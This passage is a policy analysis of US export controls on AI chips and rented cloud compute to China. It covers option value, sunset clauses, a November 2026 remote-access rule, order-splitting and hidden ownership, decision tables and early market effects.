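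Option value explains both reactions, because companies also gain from waiting to invest. Suppose a data centre costs $100 million and will be worth $150 million if chips keep arriving or $30 million if Washington cuts them off. If the chance of a cut-off is 10%, the company's expected profit from building now is $38 million. If it waits a year to see the rules and builds only if they are favourable, its expected profit is $40.9 million in today's money, at a 10% interest rate. So it waits, even though it would expect a profit from building now and a cut-off is unlikely. But if the company expects a new rule to block any later project, it gains nothing by waiting and should build at once. Pindyck's earlier article, *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, concludes that a government that wants more investment may do better with stable and credible policy than with tax incentives or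 lower interest rates.

A government might deny chips for a while, expecting to be able to sell them later, but frequent rule changes can also destroy that option. 凤凰网's *出口管制埋下伏笔！黄仁勋离职前英伟达已遭遇国产芯片冲击* (2026) reports that Chinese buyers now put stable supply ahead of performance, partly because the United States kept changing its decisions on the H20. If that is right, the changes caused some of the lasting damage to Nvidia's market that critics blame on denial. Nvidia might have kept more customers with a predictable supply of weaker chips than with an unpredictable supply of better ones.

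Rigid rules have drawbacks too. Nvidia sold the A800 and H800 for about a year before BIS closed the loophole that allowed them. The European Union's AI Act has a similar weakness. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the law lets officials update this threshold but contains no formula for doing so. Some researchers want to raise it to 10²⁶ and review it periodically. If training compute keeps doubling every six months, the new threshold will be as outdated in 20 months as the current one is today.

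The two-period example gives a rough idea of how much instability is worth accepting. If the cap has no permanent effects, starting with it and adjusting once beats selling freely forever by 11.25 − 12.5*w* points, or 8.75 points when *w* is 0.2. If the cap does lasting harm in future 1, the advantage falls to 4.75 points, and a government that upset companies and allies with constant changes could easily lose that much. One adjustment that everyone has had time to prepare for should do far less damage than the repeated reversals of 2025 and 2026. The case for adaptive policy is therefore strongest when the rules change rarely and for reasons that officials have announced.

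Sunset clauses and scheduled reviews both limit changes to known dates. Under a *sunset clause*, a rule expires unless the government renews it, so its supporters have to make their case again, as with the terrorism insurance guarantee in 2007. A *scheduled review* also requires officials to look at new evidence, but the rule stays in force if they do nothing.

Scheduled reviews are too slow to be the only safeguard. If officials had reviewed chip policy every August, they would not have considered the much shorter AI forecasts of November 2026 until the following August. Reviews suit conditions that change gradually, such as Huawei's output or the cost to American firms, but a jump in AI progress calls for a trigger that can take effect on any date.

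An expiry date also gives the other side a reason to wait. Beijing has used short extensions of its suspended rare-earth controls to keep pressure on Washington, and an American ban with an expiry date might similarly encourage Chinese companies to delay concessions until it lapsed. The consequences of a lapse matter even more. If a ban lapses because Congress is deadlocked, chips leave the country and nobody can bring them back, whereas a lapse in permission to sell costs exporters some months of revenue and the government can restore the permission later. As long as the next year or two look decisive, it is therefore safer to put the expiry date on the permission and a scheduled review on the ban.

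## Remote access: deciding on computing power that is rented

Renting out computing power can look safer than selling chips because a rental contract expires. An official who regrets letting a Chinese company buy 10,000 chips can't get them back. If the company only rented them, the data centre's operator can end the contract and let someone else use the chips. The US made little use of this difference until November 2026 because its rules didn't restrict most rentals before then.

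### How Chinese companies rented chips they couldn't buy

A cloud company installs Nvidia servers in, say, the Malaysian state of Johor. A Chinese developer rents some of the chips, sends its data and training code over the internet, and downloads the finished model's weights weeks later. The chips stay in Johor, and the developer never owns them. TMTPost's *美国纳管AI算力远程获取* (2026) points out that access to a powerful enough cluster can be worth as much to the developer as owning one. Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models this way in Southeast Asia by November 2025, according to a Financial Times report cited by 황 (2026) in *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진*.

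*ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) cites an Institute for Progress estimate that compute rented abroad makes up 23% of China's total in 2026 and could reach 32% in 2027. About two-thirds of the rented compute is in Southeast Asia. A 23% share means renting adds about 30% to the compute inside China (23 ÷ 77), half of what Cassia King thought American cloud chips could add. This gap suggests how little anyone knows about who rents what.

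The gap in the law dates back to at least January 2009, when BIS issued an opinion that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export rules. BIS repeated this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Nobody was training large language models at the time. By 2025 suppliers needed licences to rent out computing power for certain military and intelligence work, but most other rentals remained lawful.

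The Commerce Department had already tried to deal with rentals in January 2024, when it proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who were training large models that could help with cyberattacks. Officials would have learned who was renting, but the proposal would not have limited how much they rented. It also would not have covered a Malaysian company with its own Nvidia chips unless that company resold an American company's service.

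The Remote Access Security Act would go further by letting the government restrict cloud access for customers in China and other countries of concern. The House passed it in January 2026, but it is not yet law. On 4 December, Nanos and colleagues listed it among pending legislation.

### The control of 19 November 2026

BIS acted without waiting for Congress. It attached the new control to the hardware, so the company that supplies a data centre with chips needs the licence. BIS therefore did not fully abandon its old opinions on cloud computing.

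If a Japanese cloud company orders 2,000 H200s and plans to rent half of them to Tencent, its supplier has to work through several questions.

**Who is the customer?** A company counts if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Tencent's subsidiaries therefore count wherever they are. Access that a customer gets through another firm also counts.

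**How much compute will the customer get?** The limit is 12,000,000 TPP, which is about 758 H200s (15,824 TPP each) or about 330 of Nvidia's B200s (roughly 36,000 TPP each). Tencent's 1,000 H200s come to 15.8 million TPP, which is above the limit, so the supplier needs a licence.

**Are the data centres linked?** The Japanese company can't avoid the limit by putting 500 chips in Tokyo and 500 in Osaka if it runs the two sites as one. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

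**What is the compute for?** The exemption for systems that recommend products and posts doesn't extend to training or running generative AI.

Suppliers gain nothing by not asking questions, because American export law counts both being aware that something is highly probable and deliberately avoiding the facts as *knowledge*. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, under the new rule, officials presume a supplier knows about a forbidden use if the data centre will not or cannot disclose who owns it.

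The control also applies after delivery. If the Japanese company rents the chips to a carmaker and later switches them to Tencent, it needs a licence at that point, even if it had no part in the original export. Building the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't remove the requirement.

Officials review applications case by case. A data centre that was already serving Chinese customers above the limit has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or it may "face future export restrictions". Public comments close on 19 January, 29 days before that deadline, so many operators will have to choose between their customers and their chip supply before they know whether BIS will change the rule.

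*美国芯片新规对东南亚数据中心投资的影响* (曾, 2026) lists the penalties for violations as civil fines of up to $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher, and criminal penalties of up to 20 years in prison. A company can also lose its right to trade in anything subject to American export rules, which for a cloud company could be worse than a fine. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or further licence requirements.

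The rule depends on an export, a re-export or a transfer abroad, so it doesn't cover chips that never leave the United States. Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company may still lawfully build a data centre there and use it from China.

### Whether the government can take rented compute back

Rentals can be revoked, unlike sales, and the two-period example from the discussion of option value gives a rough value for this. Suppose that the four futures are equally likely, that 20% of the value is at stake before the government learns which future it is in, and that renting freely has the same immediate payoffs as selling freely. If the government learns it is in future 1, however, it can end the rentals and recover the payoff of denial from then on. Renting first then scores 59 points, compared with 51 for selling first and 57 for denying first.

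Renting beats selling by more than it beats denial. Its lead over denial is only two points, and that disappears if rentals do enough lasting damage. A customer that loses access to the chips keeps any model it has already trained. The weights of a model with 100 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. In the example, free sales do 40 points of damage in future 1. If the trained models still cause more than 10 of those 40 points after the cut-off, the government should have denied access from the start.

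Training may well meet that low standard. Running a model is different, because when the contract ends the customer loses the use of the chips and keeps only the model's answers. An official who worries mainly about what China keeps should therefore be stricter about renting out chips for training than for running models. There are exceptions, since developers can use a model's answers to train the next one.

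The government also has to act in time. Suppose that in the two futures with fast AI progress, 80% of the value is at stake before the government learns which future it is in. Renting first then scores 53, below the 54.75 for denying first. The 90-day period in the November rule shows how slow a cut-off can be. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. In 90 days, a customer with 5,000 H200s could use 10.8 million chip-hours, almost four times as many, on chips that are at least as fast.

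Washington's power to end a contract also depends on where the chips are. It can't send officials to shut down a server in Johor. For services that began before the rule, it has threatened to restrict the operator's future supply of chips. That matters a great deal to a company that wants the next generation, but much less to one that is leaving the business. Morrison Foerster adds that BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments are open to challenge. American authorities have far more direct power over a data centre in Texas, so the gap for data centres on American soil may be less of a mistake than it looks, at least if officials use it to keep Chinese customers in those data centres.

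Supporters of rentals also say that renting leaves no hardware in China. That is true only if the chips stay in the data centre, and the Megaspeed case illustrates how a rental business can give a smuggler a plausible reason to import them. Suddenly cutting off rentals might make smuggling worse. According to Nanos and colleagues, operators that had signed Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and some of the keenest buyers are likely to be in China.

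### What a cloud company can see

A cloud company always knows who pays, how many chips each customer uses and for how long, and it can measure how much power the chips draw and how much data passes between them. But it often can't see what the customer is computing, because customers who rent whole servers usually control the software on them, and few developers would let a supplier read the code or data behind their best model.

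The provider can make a reasonable guess about what a customer is running from the pattern of use. A large training run keeps thousands of chips close to full load for weeks, with heavy traffic between them. Chips that answer users' requests tend to be busier when those users are awake. But these signs don't separate all the uses that the rule treats differently. ByteDance, for example, runs TikTok's recommendation system and also develops large language models. The rule exempts the recommender but not the language models, yet both need regular training on the same kinds of chips. To tell which one ByteDance was training, the provider would need to inspect the software or trust what ByteDance told it.

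The rest of the control avoids this problem by depending on who the customer is and how much they rent, which are easier to check. The exemption is therefore the hardest part of the rule to enforce, and it applies to the kind of customer that rents the most. It still has a good purpose, because a ban on renting chips for shopping recommendations would take business from American and allied companies without obviously making anyone safer.

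Even limited monitoring could give officials useful evidence about substitution. If Chinese companies that are free to rent American chips choose Huawei's, that suggests American chips have become easy to replace. In the chip-sales example, learning for certain whether they were easy to replace was worth 7.5 points. A source that was right 80% of the time would be worth 3.5, which is more than the two-point advantage of renting over denial. A ban would remove this evidence because companies could no longer choose between American chips and Huawei's.

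The evidence would still be biased. Chinese developers who know that Washington reads the records can keep their most sensitive work on chips at home and rent only for the rest. They may also choose Huawei for political reasons, or because they don't trust Washington to leave the rental market open. Officials also learn nothing from records that stay with the cloud company. The November rule gives them some information through licence applications and monthly reports on exports to American-owned companies in the five newly restricted countries. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as a condition of the companies' exemption. 曾 reports that Malaysia is considering a law that would make data centres disclose who operates them and which GPUs they import. Those disclosures could be at least as useful as the American reports,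 because they would cover companies that never apply for a licence.

### Splitting orders and hiding owners

A customer renting just under the limit of 758 H200s could have completed V3's final training run in about five months. Leading developers now use far larger clusters, so a single rental below the limit is too small to support a frontier model. But the limit is fixed, so customers below it will be able to train more capable models each year as training becomes more efficient.

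Customers can also rent from several data centres and stay below the limit at each. Ten unrelated data centres with 750 H200s each would provide 7,500 chips, and if BIS doesn't count them as linked, none of their suppliers would need a licence. Whether this helps the customer depends on what the chips are for. Running a model is easy to split across sites, because each request goes to one site and the sites don't need to exchange data.

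Training is harder to split. In the simplest method, all the chips exchange their proposed changes to the model after every step. For a model with 100 billion parameters, that is about 200 gigabytes, which takes 16 seconds to send over a connection of 100 gigabits a second. If a step takes 10 seconds to compute, training takes 2.6 times as long with the exchange. Developers can reduce the delay by letting each site work alone for longer. Exchanging once every 100 steps cuts the delay to 1.6%, though the model may learn less from each step. The threshold therefore makes training less efficient for developers who split it across sites, but not impossible.

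It is also unclear whether ten data centres count as "linked" if only a customer's own software connects them. The definition includes digital links, so BIS could argue that they do. But the operators might not know about one another, and the control depends on what a supplier knows. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be important subjects for public comment.

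Hidden ownership is an older problem. A Chinese company can rent computing power through a Singaporean firm with local directors, or through a reseller that mixes many customers' work. Garcia Herrero, who studies this market, estimates that known owners and tenants link 32% of live data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia to China, but can't identify the tenants of roughly another 30%. If all of them were Chinese, the figure would be 63%.

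The presumption of knowledge is a sensible response, because a data centre can find out who its customers are more easily than BIS can. It works less well against a customer who supplies convincing false papers. A cloud company could compare the papers with other evidence, such as where the engineers log in from and who ultimately pays, but a determined customer can disguise these too. Hiding one tenant that uses 50,000 chips is probably much harder than hiding fifty that use 700 each, so splitting orders and hiding owners work best together.

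### A decision table for rentals

Suppose the United States already refuses to sell China advanced chips and now has three options for rentals of computing power. It can ban them, allow only those below a size threshold, or allow large ones too if the provider identifies the customer, reports how much the customer uses, and can end the contract. The payoffs are again invented.

| Policy | Future 1: fast progress, hard to replace | Future 2: fast progress, easy to replace | Future 3: slow progress, hard to replace | Future 4: slow progress, easy to replace |
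|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 40 | 35 | 50 | 35 |
| Threshold | 38 | 40 | 55 | 50 |
| Monitoring | 25 | 50 | 65 | 70 |

The ban has the same payoffs as Deny in the chip-sales table. Monitoring scores only 25 in future 1 because the government ends the rentals partway through and customers keep the models they have trained.

The next table shows the policy each rule selects. It also covers two possible failures. If providers can't tell who their customers are, monitoring scores 5 in future 1 instead of 25. If customers can easily split their orders, the threshold scores 20 in future 1 instead of 38.

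| Rule | Both safeguards work | Monitoring fails | Customers split orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, equal odds | Monitoring | Monitoring | Monitoring |
| Minimax regret | Monitoring | Threshold | Monitoring |
| Robust satisficing, at least 45 points | Monitoring | Monitoring | Monitoring |
| Maximin | Threshold | Threshold | Ban |
| Maxmin expected utility, future 1 between 10% and 60% | Threshold | Threshold | Ban |

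As long as the threshold holds, all five rules would allow some rentals. They disagree about how many. The rules that focus on bad outcomes prefer small rentals, and the others mostly prefer large ones under supervision. Only the two most cautious rules ever choose a ban, and only when splitting makes the threshold ineffective. (An official who uses expected value would also choose a ban if future 1 had more than about an 81% chance.)

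The result depends heavily on the assumption that a ban is permanent. If officials could lift it later and the customers came back, the ban would score much higher in futures 2 to 4, and a short ban while officials learned more could be the best first step. But the market may not recover quickly. Faisal reports that analysts at S&P Global Ratings expect operators and lenders to stay cautious even if Washington reversed the rule immediately.

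On paper, the November rule combines the threshold with monitoring. Small rentals need no licence under the remote-access control, and officials can attach conditions to licences for large ones. In practice, that combination depends on whether BIS grants the licences. If it refuses nearly all of them, only the threshold is left. If data centres also turn away small Chinese customers to avoid trouble, the rule will have the effect of a ban that policymakers did not choose.

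### Early effects on the market

Early reports suggest that companies are being more cautious than the rule requires. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the new list, according to a Chosun Biz report that Nanos and colleagues cite. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers there that they can't deliver servers already on order. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis: US rule on Nov 19 closes remote-access loophole* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule.

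That figure is hard to interpret. It combines delays with cancellations, although a delayed data centre will still provide computing power once it opens. No one can say how much of the figure comes from the remote-access control, either. The licence requirement for five countries took effect on the same day, and Washington blacklisted Megaspeed a few days later, so suppliers had several reasons to stop shipments.

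Lending has slowed as well. Faisal, relaying a Bloomberg report, describes four loans worth a combined $7.8 billion that face delays, extra reviews or missing lenders. No deal had been reported cancelled. The largest is a $6.6 billion loan for Bridge Data Centres, whose Malaysian sites serve ByteDance. Citigroup and JPMorgan added a clause that makes Bridge responsible for complying with American export controls and could let lenders declare a default if it doesn't. Bankers in Singapore thought that lending for GPUs in the region could slow by 6 to 12 months. Some of these loans probably pay for business that SemiAnalysis also counted, so adding the two totals would count that business twice.

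Malaysia has a lot at stake, since data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) quotes a property consultant who said that investors had become more selective but had not pulled out. An unnamed former manager of a Malaysian project said that up to half of the future capacity signed for in Southeast Asia might never be built, and that operators had reserved more electricity than they were sure to need in order to lock in the price. Some of that capacity might therefore have disappeared even without the rule.

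The move to Chinese chips is so far mostly a prediction. Garcia Herrero estimates that two leading Chinese chips, Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590, perform 55% to 75% below an H100. Replacing 758 H200s would therefore take roughly 1,700 to 3,000 of them, before counting losses from weaker software or connections. Chinese AI companies also have to compete with makers of phone and car chips for SMIC's limited capacity. TMTPost still expects some customers to switch, which is more plausible over several years than over the next few months.

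Using a foreign cloud does little to avoid the control if the cloud runs on American chips, because the control applies to data centres anywhere. Garcia Herrero reports that deals in Japan are already under review and that the rule may cover ByteDance's data centres in Finland. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may instead train more of their models inside China and run them abroad. Running a model is easy to divide into small rentals, which could stay below the rule's threshold. Fewer models would also be trained in rented data centres, which would reduce a lasting harm, since cutting off access can't undo the training of a model. But the training would then depend on chips inside China, including smuggled ones, and no cloud company could report on it.

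Better evidence should arrive soon. Garcia Herrero suggests watching the price of renting GPUs, Malaysia's server imports, cancelled leases and the number of licences Washington grants for Chinese tenants. The number of licences will be the most informative, because it will show whether "case by case" review differs in practice from refusal. If American cloud companies take over the space that Chinese tenants leave, most of the hardware would stay in use and chipmakers would lose little. Asian operators and their lenders would bear most of the cost.

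### Licensing the model instead of the chip

In 2026 the US government also used a letter to require licences for foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The letter controlled finished models, whereas the November rule controls the chips on which customers can train or run almost any model. The November rule also removed the export classification that the AI Diffusion Rule had created to control model weights.

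Access to a hosted model is easier to monitor and revoke than access to rented chips, so on those grounds the case for allowing some access is stronger for hosted models. The developer keeps the weights, receives every request and can close an account within minutes. A customer that loses access keeps only the answers, although it could use them to train another model (distillation).

A control on named models also covers much less. It does nothing about a Chinese developer that rents 10,000 chips to train a competitor, and officials have to revisit it whenever a new model appears. But it can affect far more people. The November rule applies to companies that rent hundreds of chips and come from a short list of countries, while a licence requirement for all foreign access to a model affects a hospital in Canada as much as a laboratory in Shanghai. Controlling access to named models is also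 a bigger legal change. People use a hosted model without downloading it, and Wiley notes that BIS has historically not treated this kind of foreign use of software on an American server as an export.
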